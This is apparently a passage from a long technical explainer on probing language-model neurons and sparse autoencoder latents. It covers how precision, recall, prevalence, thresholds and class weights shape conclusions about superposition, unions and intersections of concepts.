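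The adpositions may not have lowered the precision at all. If the negative examples for passive verbs were all other verbs, as they were for verb tense, the test set contained no adpositions. The false positives would then have been other verbs, including participles, and the neuron's firing on words like "by" would not have affected the precision.

### Verbs: high precision, low recall

A probe for verbs in the same model selected neuron L9.N7566, in the next layer. Nearly everything that passed this probe's threshold was a verb, so the errors to examine were the verbs it missed. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neuron fires on most verbs, especially infinitives such as "to write", but not on these:

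- passive verbs, such as "written" in "the letter was written"
- verb forms used as adjectives, such as "broken" in "a broken window"
- plural root verbs, which are the main verbs of sentences with plural subjects, such as "play" in "the children play outside"
- past participles in certain other grammatical roles.

The neuron fires on most verbs but has low recall, possibly because many of these activations are too weak to pass the probe's threshold. "Low" may also just mean lower than its precision.

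The form of a word can't fully explain when the neuron is active, so context must matter too. The neuron is especially active on infinitives ("to play") but inactive on plural root verbs ("they play"), although the two usually look the same in English. Several of the missed groups consist of past participles, which might suggest that the neuron responds to certain verb endings, but endings can't explain this difference.

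The scores alone could not have shown this, since a neuron that fired only on common verbs could have had the same scores. Barez and colleagues give word frequency as an example of a property that correlates with part of speech and can mislead a probe. One could test for this by comparing verbs with equally common nouns.

L8.N8915 fires on passive verbs, while L9.N7566 fires on verbs that are not passive. The team did not report ablating either neuron or testing whether the two interact, so it is unclear whether the model divides verbs between them. They conclude only that researchers shouldn't expect a model to use the same grammatical categories as people do.

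### Two checks on a neuron's meaning

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, but these can give a misleading picture of its weaker activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also computed its average activation for each token in the vocabulary. If token $v$ occurs $n_v$ times in a body of text, the average for neuron $i$ is

$$\bar a_i(v) = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{t:\,x_t = v} a_i(t)$$

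Sorting the vocabulary by this average shows which words the neuron generally responds to. For instance, neurons selected for athletes' names turned out to respond mostly to words about a sport in general. But the average can hide a response that depends on context. If most occurrences of "return" come from languages other than Go, the Go neuron's average for that word will be low.

The other check concerns what the neuron does to the model's output. When neuron $i$ is active, the MLP adds $a_i$ times a fixed vector $w^{\text{out}}_i$ to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities. If we ignore later layers and the final rescaling, the neuron changes the logit of token $v$ by

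$$\Delta\,\text{logit}_v = a_i\,\big(W_U\, w^{\text{out}}_i\big)_v$$

The team applied this to neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the logits of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lower-case ones. Words such as "However" and "Finally" rise the most, while the names of chemical elements and other proper nouns fall the most among capitalised tokens. The lower-case tokens that rise the most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help with web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence.

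Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used output weights to find neurons that raise or lower the probability of a set of tokens. One neuron makes every whole number between 1700 and 2050 less likely, so it apparently suppresses years. A description based only on the text that activates a neuron can miss such a role. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared automatic descriptions based on inputs with descriptions based on outputs. Descriptions that combined the two best predicted both when a unit activates and what effect it has.

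### Why accurate neurons may have little effect

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that indicate a person's gender, their occupation and whether they are alive. They prompted the model with a few solved examples and asked it to classify people by these properties. Ablating individual neurons had very little effect on its answers.

They offer two possible explanations. The model may have computed the fact earlier, so the neuron only responds to a result that other parts of the model use. Or several neurons may carry the same information, so the others are enough when one is ablated. Ablating one neuron at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

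Redundancy of this kind does occur. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, identified six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them has almost no effect. Removing all six on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, from an average starting value of 0.57. Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. The six neurons are in six different layers, so a sparse probe that reads one layer could find at most one of them, however large k is.

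*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that a neuron can detect a concept before the model makes much use of it. The team trained a 1-sparse probe on every neuron in Pythia 70M to distinguish German from English, and repeated this on checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. At some point in training, 229 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85, compared with 0.67 for always answering "German" on this balanced data. The team then fixed each neuron at its average activation on English text. This mean ablation removes the information about German but keeps the neuron's usual level of activity. For most of the 229 neurons, it had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language.

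Since the team ablated these neurons one at a time, redundancy could explain some of the null results. The neuron L3N669 is more revealing. Its F1 was 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30, but ablating it raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by more than 10% at checkpoint 100. Its F1 could rise only slightly after checkpoint 20, so better detection of German can't explain most of the growth in the effect of ablation.

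Quirke and colleagues separated the neuron's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers to find out what had changed. They measured the direct effect by ablating the neuron while restoring the later layers' activations to their original values, and the indirect effect by leaving the neuron intact while giving the later layers their activations from the ablated run. Both effects were large. The neuron directly raises the logits of common German tokens and hardly affects common English ones. It also enables neurons in later layers that complete frequent three-token German sequences. The model had learned to predict these sequences early in training, and only gradually came to depend on the German neuron for them. The team chose sequences for which the neuron mattered, so the result doesn't show how often the model relies on it for German in general.

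Selecting neurons by their activation can also miss the ones that matter most to the model's output. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compared two ways of finding neurons for a language in LLaMA 2 7B. One selects neurons that are more likely to be active in that language, and the other selects those that contribute most to the output. Zeroing the activation-based Vietnamese neurons barely changed the score on a Vietnamese reading test, from 0.372 to 0.383, while zeroing the output-based ones lowered it to 0.223. Zeroing the output-based neurons also lowered the English score from 0.458 to 0.352, so they were hardly specific to Vietnamese. For Chinese, zeroing the output-based neurons did less damage than zeroing random ones.

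In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined both detection and use in GPT-2 XL. They first tested 300 neurons for which GPT-4 had written explanations with high confidence scores. They define precision and recall the other way round from this report. By this report's definitions, the neurons had an average recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50 for the concepts in their explanations.

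Huang and colleagues then replaced a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the value from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron had this kind of effect, but changing larger groups did affect the model's behaviour. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations correlated best with the concept accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. Correlation is therefore a useful guide to which neurons matter for a concept, even when no single neuron determines the answer.

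A similar pattern appears with SAE latents. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a dense probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They made two rankings of the latents, one by how much weight the probe effectively gave them and one by how sensitive the model's answer of "True" or "False" was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 23 latents that ranked highly in both changed 10.5% of the answers. Removing 23 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 5.9%, and removing 23 random ones changed 1.0%.

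Conversely, a probe can recover little from activations that strongly affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In their middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the models' answers, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the same positions, but replacing the activations had no effect.

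## Groups of units: compound words, athletes and parts of speech

Many concepts can be probed well with a few neurons but not with one. Suppose the best neuron for a concept reaches an F1 of 0.5 and the best three together reach 1. Superposition could explain this, with each neuron responding to the concept and also to unrelated things, and the probe becoming reliable by requiring several neurons to be active at once. The concept could also be a union of narrower concepts, each with its own neuron, so that the probe needs all the neurons to cover every case.

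Adding neurons to a probe raises F1 both when a feature is in superposition and when it is a union of more specific features, so Gurnee and colleagues warn against treating a rise in F1 as proof of superposition. Precision and recall are more informative because the added neurons improve precision under superposition and recall in a union.

### Compound words

The two tokens in "social security" together mean something that neither means alone. Gurnee and colleagues expected the early layers of a model to combine such tokens into meaningful units, and they expected to find superposition there because common phrases far outnumber neurons.

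To test this, they took the thousand most frequent two-word sequences in part of the Pile and kept only those where the probability of each word given the other was below 0.3. From these they picked 21 phrases by hand, including "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "living room". For each phrase they collected 2,000 short passages ending in it, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. The probe used the activations on the last token. A neuron that responds to every "security" would do badly, because it would also fire on phrases like "national security".

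For every phrase, the team found many individual neurons that separated positive from negative examples almost perfectly. These neurons also fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases when the team recorded them on a much larger body of text. Neuron L1.N111 in Pythia 70M, for example, fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words starting with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects a German spelling pattern.

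All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision. Polysemanticity is a better explanation for this than each neuron representing a broader concept, because "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no obvious broader concept in common.

A simple example shows how several such neurons can still identify a phrase. Take 100,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are positive, so the prevalence is 1%. Each neuron fires on every positive and, independently of the others, on 3% of the negatives. One neuron then produces 2,970 false positives, and its precision is 1,000/3,970, or 0.25. If two neurons must both be active, only about 89 negatives pass and precision rises to 0.92. With three, about 3 negatives pass and precision is 0.997. In general, if $\pi$ is the prevalence and $q$ is each neuron's false positive rate,

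$$\text{precision}(k) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,q^k}$$

while recall stays at 1 for every $k$.

The calculation depends on the neurons having different false positives. If 1% of the negatives activated every neuron in the group, precision could not exceed 0.50, however many neurons the probe used.

It also helps explain why single neurons looked so good in the original dataset. A fifth of that dataset was positive, and at that prevalence one neuron from the example would have a precision of 0.89. All the negatives also shared a word with the target phrase, so a neuron could fire on thousands of unrelated phrases without affecting its score.

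For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that were mostly more active on the phrase than on other phrases containing just one of its words. Each neuron also fired on unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. One very active neuron could push the sum over the threshold alone on unrelated text, but the near-perfect separation indicates that this rarely happened in the text they examined.

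### Why phrases suit superposition

Only one two-word phrase can end at any token, so the model never has to represent "social security" and "prime factors" at the same position. It only has to distinguish them, which is easier because a threshold can separate a strong activation from a weak one.

The toy networks described earlier could store rare concepts together because they seldom coincided. Two phrases never do.

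Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the model's weights. They started from an idealised network that stores $n$ mutually exclusive concepts in two dimensions, as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius $\alpha$. To read a concept back, the network takes the dot product with that concept's point, adds an offset $b$ and applies ReLU. The result should be 1 for the correct concept and 0 for its nearest neighbours, so

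$$\alpha^2 + b = 1, \qquad \alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n) + b = 0$$

With 5 concepts, this gives $\alpha^2 \approx 1.45$ and $b \approx -0.45$. With 20 concepts, the points are closer together, and the values become 20.4 and −19.4. Storing more concepts in the same space therefore requires larger weights and a more negative offset.

The team multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its offset in every layer of all seven models. The early layers had the pattern that the construction predicts, so the team suggests that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. This evidence is indirect because, as the team points out, the construction describes how a model might store concepts in the residual stream rather than how neurons compute them, and something other than superposition could produce the same weights.

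They also measured the probe's logistic loss as $k$ grew, using the second to fifth layers of Pythia 1B. The loss fell steadily up to a certain $k$ and then stopped improving. The team suggest that this $k$ may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. F1 is less useful here because it is already close to its maximum when $k$ is small. A wider gap between the phrase and its alternatives may still help the model after the probe has stopped making errors.

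### Athletes

The athlete data consisted of passages ending in the name of someone who plays American football, association football, baseball, basketball or ice hockey. Gurnee and colleagues found a separate neuron for each sport, although the ice hockey neuron appears to be a neuron for Canada.

A probe for athletes in general can combine the neurons for individual sports, even if there is no athlete neuron. In the simplest case, there are three sports with equally many athletes, and each neuron fires on all the athletes in its sport and on nothing else. Recall is then one third with one neuron, two thirds with two and 1 with all three, while precision stays at 1.

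| Neurons | Superposition: precision | Superposition: recall | Superposition: F1 | Union: precision | Union: recall | Union: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The F1 columns look similar, but the precision and recall columns do not. This contrast is inferred from the definitions under simple assumptions. Gurnee and colleagues plotted F1 against $k$ and did not report how precision and recall each changed.

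A linear probe on three neurons can learn either an OR rule or an AND rule with the same weights. If each neuron's activation is 0 or 1 and every weight is 1, a probe with an offset of −0.5 classifies an input as positive when any of the neurons is active, while one with an offset of −2.5 does so only when all three are. Training sets the offset to fit the data, so you can't tell from a list of the selected neurons which rule the probe has learned.

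Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active at the same time. In a union of neurons for different sports, usually only one is active on each positive example, since most athletes play one sport. Under superposition, several are active together whenever the concept is present. This check needs no new probe, only the activations of the selected neurons on the positive examples.

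A union also raises doubts about whether the model represents the labelled concept. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes an imaginary network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circle or red square. A linear probe could detect red perfectly by adding up all the red neurons. But Olah doubts that we should describe this network as having a concept of red, because each neuron represents only a specific combination. The same could be true of "athlete" in a model that has neurons only for individual sports.

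Real neurons separate groups less cleanly than the ones in these examples. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of about 1,500 athletes plays. They found a neuron, L5N6045, that is more active on baseball players than on basketball or American football players. Its AUROC is 0.893, which means that a randomly chosen baseball player activates it less than a randomly chosen athlete from the other two sports about one time in nine. The model does use the neuron, since fixing it at its average activation raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284.

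In news text, the neuron fired in passages about baseball and sometimes other sports, such as cricket. In Wikipedia text, it also fired on apparently unrelated tokens, including "External" in the heading "External Links". The team did not investigate this in detail, but they think the neuron probably isn't monosemantic. If so, it could belong to a union when the data contains only athletes and still be polysemantic in ordinary text. Superposition and unions are not mutually exclusive, and which one a researcher finds can depend on the text used.

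### Living female footballers

A third possibility is that the concept is an intersection of other concepts, which neither precision and recall nor the co-activation check can identify. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for living female footballers. Pythia 6.9B has neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so it could represent such a player by activating those two and a football neuron, without any neuron for the combination.

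Suppose that 60% of the people in a dataset are alive, 20% are female and 10% are footballers, and that these properties are independent. Suppose also that three neurons each detect one of these properties perfectly. The football neuron alone finds all the living female footballers, but only 12% of footballers are both female and alive, so its precision is 0.12. Adding the gender neuron raises precision to 0.60, and adding the neuron for being alive raises it to 1. Recall is 1 at every step.

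No neuron in this example is polysemantic, but the pattern is the same as in superposition. The co-activation check also gives the same result, because all three neurons are active on every positive example.

False positives can help distinguish the two. The football neuron's false positives are all footballers, while those of a polysemantic neuron would come from unrelated phrases. A researcher could also probe for each property separately. If the same neuron accurately identifies footballers in general, an intersection is more likely. Both tests require that someone has thought of the right property and that the dataset contains the unrelated text on which a polysemantic neuron would fire.

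Olah calls this way of combining independent concepts "composition" and argues that it competes with superposition for the same space. Four neurons that are each on or off have 16 possible states. A network could use them to represent either four properties that occur in any combination or 16 separate items of which only one is ever present, but not both. Networks can mix the two strategies when only a few of many properties are present at once, which is typical of text.

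A network can also build an intersection over several layers. A probe of one layer would then find only some of the neurons involved. Gurnee and colleagues consider it almost certain that models do this, but they left the problem for later work.

### Parts of speech in sparse autoencoder latents

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, examined larger groups of units. They used an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on the residual stream near the end of Llama 3 8B. Their text came from GUM, a collection of about 252,000 English tokens in which every word has one of 17 part-of-speech labels.

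For each part of speech, they trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the latents and ranked those with positive weights. They then went down the ranking until at least one of the chosen latents was active on 95% of the words with that label. If $T_c$ is the set of words with label $c$ and $L_c^{(k)}$ is the set of the top $k$ latents, the quantity that must reach 0.95 is

$$\text{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some latent in } L_c^{(k)} \text{ is active on } t\big]$$

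The resulting groups varied widely in size. About 4 latents were enough for coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Nouns needed 34, proper nouns 60 and adjectives about 80. The 17 groups contained 498 different latents, 12% of which belonged to more than one group.

For 11 of the 17 part-of-speech labels, the label's group of units was active on at least 95% of the label's words in held-out text. Most of the other groups came close, and the lowest figure was 73%, for the label X, which covers words that fit nowhere else. High recall is not surprising, because the team chose each group to reach 95% on the training text. The held-out result shows that the groups generalize to new text of the same kind, but not that they are specific to their part of speech.

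The team tested the groups on simple sentences such as "I see the dog", built from 160 nouns and 20 verbs. They counted a part of speech as predicted whenever any latent in its group was active. Average recall was 0.94, but average precision was only 0.19, so about five groups were active on each word and at most one of them was correct. Some errors came from latents that respond to the first word of any sentence. When the team put "1." in front of a sentence, these activations moved from "I" to the new first token.

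### Why an any-member rule has high recall and low precision

Adding a latent to such a group can find more true cases but can never remove a false positive. If each of $k$ latents is active on a share $p$ of the positives and $q$ of the negatives, independently of the others, then

$$\text{recall} = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = 1-(1-q)^k$$

The group for nouns has 34 latents, and nouns make up about 16.5% of the words in the training text. Suppose that each latent is active on 8.4% of nouns and 1% of other words. A single latent then has a recall of 0.08 and a precision of 0.62. The whole group has a recall of 0.95, but its precision is only 0.39 because at least one of its latents is active on 29% of other words.

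The rule suits a perfect union, in which no member produces false positives, but it is particularly bad for superposition. For the three compound-word neurons in the earlier example, it would lower precision from 0.25 with one neuron to 0.15 with two and 0.10 with three. Requiring all three to be active gave a precision of 0.997.

A fitted linear probe avoids much of this problem. It can give more weight to reliable latents and require more total evidence before it predicts the label. It can also use negative weights, so a latent typical of verbs counts against the label "noun". It also uses each latent's activation strength, whereas the any-member rule treats a barely active latent like a very active one.

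Bondielli and colleagues also trained such a classifier on the 498 latents to choose among all 17 labels. For nouns it had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.87, and its overall accuracy was 0.89. These scores cover 177,410 words, about 70% of the collection, so they probably include the training text. Cross-validated accuracy on held-out text was only slightly lower, at 0.87. The groups' low precision therefore comes mostly from the rule for combining latents, although the classifier and the groups were scored on different text.

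Even the fitted classifier had high recall and low precision for the rarest labels. For the label X, recall was 0.88 and precision was 0.14. Only 331 words had this label, so wrongly assigning it to about 1% of the other words produced roughly six false positives for every true positive.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests on artificial data, also counts a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero. It avoids the problem of combining latents by scoring each one separately against the concept that fits it best.

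### What the part-of-speech groups represent

Many of the mistakes on held-out text make linguistic sense. Latents selected for adjectives are often active on nouns. Those for verbs overlap with those for nouns, and English has pairs such as "to drink" and "the drink". Latents for subordinating conjunctions are also active on prepositions, and words such as "after" and "since" can be either. These latents seem to respond to word forms or contexts that several parts of speech share. Under the usual interpretation of low precision, they represent something broader than the label rather than a collection of unrelated concepts.

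To measure the overlap, Bondielli and colleagues divided the rate at which a category's own group is active on that category's words by the sum of all 17 groups' rates on those words. This ratio averaged 0.27. From their figures, about three groups, including the noun group, are active on a typical noun, and about ten are active on a typical interjection. The ratio differs from precision, which for the noun group also depends on how often the group is active on other words and how common those words are.

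The size of a group may reflect vocabulary more than grammar. English has only a few coordinating conjunctions, so a model with a latent for each word would need only a few latents to cover them all. Bondielli and colleagues interpret the differences in group size mainly as differences in how many forms each category has. A group of word-specific latents is a union, like the group of sport neurons. A probe could recognise every conjunction with such a group even if the SAE had no latent for conjunctions in general.

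They tested how much word identity matters with a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. Accuracy fell from 0.88 with the real labels to 0.54 with random ones, and they conclude that word identity plays only a minor role. But a probe on the model's embeddings, which represent each token without its context, also reached 0.88. Most English words have a usual part of speech, and related words have similar embeddings, so a probe can do well without using context or memorising each word. Together, the results suggest that the probe learns something general about words, but they don't suggest that it relies much on context.

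As another check, the team replaced some of the 498 latents with random ones and retrained the classifier. Accuracy was 0.69 with half replaced and about 0.24 with all replaced, which confirms that the selected latents carry far more information than random ones. This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because most latents in a large SAE are inactive on nearly all tokens.

The team repeated parts of the analysis near the beginning and in the middle of the model. The total number of selected latents changed little, from 530 in layer 2 to 501 in layer 15 and 498 in layer 30. The numbers for individual categories changed more. Prepositions needed 71 latents in layer 2 and 16 in layer 30, while nouns went from 12 to 34.

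### F1 against k in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues examined how F1 changes with $k$ to see whether larger models represent concepts with fewer neurons. They used adaptive thresholding to train probes with $k$ from 256 down to 1, and averaged the best-layer F1 within each collection of concepts.

On average, detecting a concept took fewer neurons in larger models, but this depended on the concept. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words showed little change. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

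The team suggests two processes that could explain this mixture. Larger models may learn more concepts, starting with those that most improve prediction. Small models would then have neurons for common grammatical categories, while neurons for people's occupations would appear only in large ones. Larger models may also split a broad concept into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphasis in online posts.

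Splitting makes a concept appear less sparse in probing results, although each neuron has become more specific. If a neuron for all capitals is replaced by three that each cover a third of the cases, the recall of the best single neuron falls from 1 to 0.33, its precision stays the same, and the probe needs all three neurons to recover the original F1. Chanin and colleagues later tested for splitting in SAEs by looking for a jump in F1 as the probe used more features, but the jump alone would not distinguish splitting from superposition.

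Comparisons between models of different sizes are also biased towards larger models. A larger model has more layers and neurons from which to pick the best, which tends to raise its score even if its neurons are no more specialised. For this comparison, Gurnee and colleagues used random mixtures without selection as the baseline, which does not fully correct for the bias.

### Falsehoods

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect false statements and found no sign of a sparse representation. Their dataset contained factual sentences with correct and incorrect endings. Probes that used few neurons did poorly, and performance kept improving until about $k = 1{,}024$, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer.

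Neither a small union nor a few neurons in superposition would produce such a slow rise. A large number of weak correlations would. Suppose that half the statements are false and that each neuron's average activation differs between true and false statements by only 0.08 standard deviations. If the neurons are independent and equally informative, with normally distributed activations, the best probe on $k$ of them has an accuracy of

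$$\Phi\big(0.04\sqrt{k}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One neuron would then be right 52% of the time, 100 neurons 66% and 1,024 neurons 90%. Precision and recall would rise together, and no individual neuron would be worth studying.

The team doubt that the probe detected falsehood. They think it picked up a pattern of activity that occurs when a sentence ends unexpectedly, as most of the false statements in this dataset would. Testing the probe on true statements with surprising endings, and on false statements that many people believe, would help show which of the two it detects.

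The team's filter kept the same number of neurons, 1,024, for each layer in their other experiments. If they used the filter here too, the improvement may have stopped because no candidate neurons were left to add. In that case, the result shows roughly how widely the information is spread, but not how many neurons are involved.

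## A neuron for paper titles: how negatives, thresholds and class weights move the scores

Gurnee and colleagues built a dataset from the LaTeX source of 4,486 arXiv papers, each cut off after 1,024 tokens. They used it to look for neurons that detect whether a token belongs to the paper's title, and found one with an F1 above 0.95. But fewer than half of all the tokens that activated this neuron were in paper titles, and the rest were in section titles.

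The high score came from the choice of examples. In the LaTeX collection, about 26% of the examples for a typical concept are positive, while a title takes up only a tiny part of a paper. If the negatives are random tokens from the rest of the paper, very few of them are in section titles, so the neuron's main error hardly affects the score.

The effect can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first 1,024 tokens of a paper contain 15 title tokens and 18 section-title tokens, and a neuron fires on all 33 and nothing else. Its precision on those 1,024 tokens is 15/33, or 0.45. In a dataset with 26% positives and random negatives, only 1.8% of the negatives are section-title tokens, so precision is 0.95, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.98.

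A plot of the activations can be just as misleading if it scales both classes to the same size. The section titles then appear as a small bump containing 1.8% of the negatives, even though they outnumber the title tokens in the paper.

### How prevalence changes precision

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, which is the share of negatives that the probe calls positive. Among $n$ tokens, $\pi n$ have the concept and $(1-\pi)n$ do not, so the probe makes $\pi R n$ correct positive calls and $(1-\pi)Fn$ wrong ones. Therefore

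$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Recall involves only the positives, so it doesn't depend on $\pi$. A probe with $R = 0.90$ and $F = 0.02$ gives these scores:

| Prevalence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.978 | 0.90 | 0.938 |
| 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.90 | 0.909 |
| 0.11 | 0.848 | 0.90 | 0.873 |
| 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.90 | 0.082 |

In the datasets of Gurnee and colleagues, the share of positive examples was 0.11 for languages, 0.20 for parts of speech and compound words, and 0.50 for a person's gender. The same probe would therefore look somewhat better on gender than on languages. This difference is small compared with the effect when only one example in a thousand is positive, where 96% of the positive calls are wrong.

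Even a very low false positive rate can be too high for a rare concept. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a classifier that finds every positive and has a false positive rate of 1%. If there is one positive for every hundred negatives, half of its detections are false positives. For our probe to reach a precision of 0.9 at a prevalence of 0.001, its false positive rate would have to fall from 0.02 to 0.0001.

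Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. The compound-word datasets had 8,000 negatives per phrase. Even if a probe made no errors on them, its actual false positive rate could be almost 0.0004, at the 95% confidence level. For a phrase that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, that rate would mean a precision of only 0.03.

The formula also assumes that $F$ is the same in the dataset and in ordinary text. This assumption is reasonable when the negatives are a random sample of ordinary text, but not when the researcher picked them for a purpose.

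### Moving the threshold

Raising a 1-sparse probe's threshold removes false positives but also loses some true cases, so precision usually rises and recall falls. Gurnee and colleagues mention the threshold and the class weights as two ways to favour precision or recall.

Consider a neuron whose activation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 3 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. In this case, logistic regression can learn the true probability of the concept at every activation. The threshold can then be stated as a probability:

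| Prevalence | Positive if probability is at least | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

At each prevalence, the middle threshold gives the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for accurate probabilities this threshold is always half of the best achievable F1. The reason is easiest to see from the formula

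$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{(TP + FP) + (TP + FN)}$$

The second bracket is the number of actual positives, which is fixed. If the probe accepts one more token, and that token has the concept with probability $s$, the numerator grows by $2s$ on average and the denominator by 1. This raises the score only if $2s$ exceeds the current $F_1$, so the probe should stop accepting tokens at $s = F_1/2$. Since $F_1$ cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5.

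The worse a classifier is, the lower the threshold that maximises its expected F1. If a neuron carries no information about the concept, labelling every token positive maximises expected F1. Recall is then 1, precision equals the prevalence $\pi$, and F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. An uninformative neuron can therefore have high recall and low precision, which someone might mistake for a sign that it represents a broader concept.

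Lipton and colleagues came across this problem when they assigned subject labels to biomedical articles. Their system chose among 26,853 labels, with thresholds that maximised F1 averaged over labels. It gave several very rare labels, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The classifier had almost no information about platypuses, and its best F1 for that label was below 0.0005.

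When researchers choose the threshold from data, an uninformative classifier's highest-scoring example may happen to be positive, and if the label is rare, accepting only that example can then give the best F1 on the data. Lipton and colleagues show that this risk stays roughly constant until the number of examples reaches about $(1-\pi)/\pi^2$, where $\pi$ is the label's prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.001, that is almost a million examples. Researchers therefore need separate data to measure how well a tuned threshold works.

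### What balanced class weights do

Gurnee and colleagues used balanced class weights, which give the positives and the negatives equal total weight in the loss. With a prevalence of $\pi$, each positive has a weight of $1/(2\pi)$ and each negative a weight of $1/(2(1-\pi))$. At a prevalence of 0.2, an error on a positive adds four times as much to the loss as the same error on a negative.

To see how this changes the probe, take all tokens with a particular activation. Let $p$ be the true share that have the concept, and $q$ the probability that the probe gives them. Their average loss is

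$$-\frac{p}{2\pi}\log q \;-\; \frac{1-p}{2(1-\pi)}\log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The probe predicts that the concept is present when $q$ is at least 0.5, which by this equation happens exactly when $p$ is at least $\pi$. Balanced weights therefore move the threshold on the true probability from 0.5 to $\pi$, as in the last row for each prevalence in the table above. The probe then predicts the concept for any token that is at least as likely as average to have it, which favours recall when positives are rare.

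This derivation assumes that the probe is well specified, meaning that the true log-odds of the concept are a linear function of the activations. In that case, balancing leaves the weights on the neurons unchanged and only adds $\log((1-\pi)/\pi)$ to the offset. If the probe is not well specified, or if training includes a penalty on large weights, this result is only approximately true.

A balanced probe also gives probabilities that are too high. At a prevalence of 0.01, it assigns a probability of 92% to an example whose true probability is 10%. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, cites simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues in which resampling the data to balance the classes made logistic regression overestimate probabilities in this way. The resampled models found more of the positive cases, but moving the threshold would have done the same.

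With more than one input, class weights and thresholds can have different effects. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes an artificial dataset in which about 2% of the examples are positive. Adjusting the class weights during training gave an F1 of at most 58.0%, and also tuning the threshold afterwards raised it to the highest value possible for that type of classifier. With a single neuron, changing the class weights can't do anything that moving the threshold couldn't, as long as the neuron's weight keeps the same sign, because tokens with higher activations always rank first.

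### Is low precision a property of the neuron?

The normally distributed neuron shows why precision and recall at a single threshold are hard to interpret. At a prevalence of 0.01, an ordinary probe has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.49, which suggests a neuron for something narrower than the concept. A balanced probe on the same neuron has a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 0.93, which suggests a broader concept or a polysemantic neuron. Even at a prevalence of 0.20, as in the part-of-speech data, balancing changes the scores from precision slightly above recall to recall clearly above precision.

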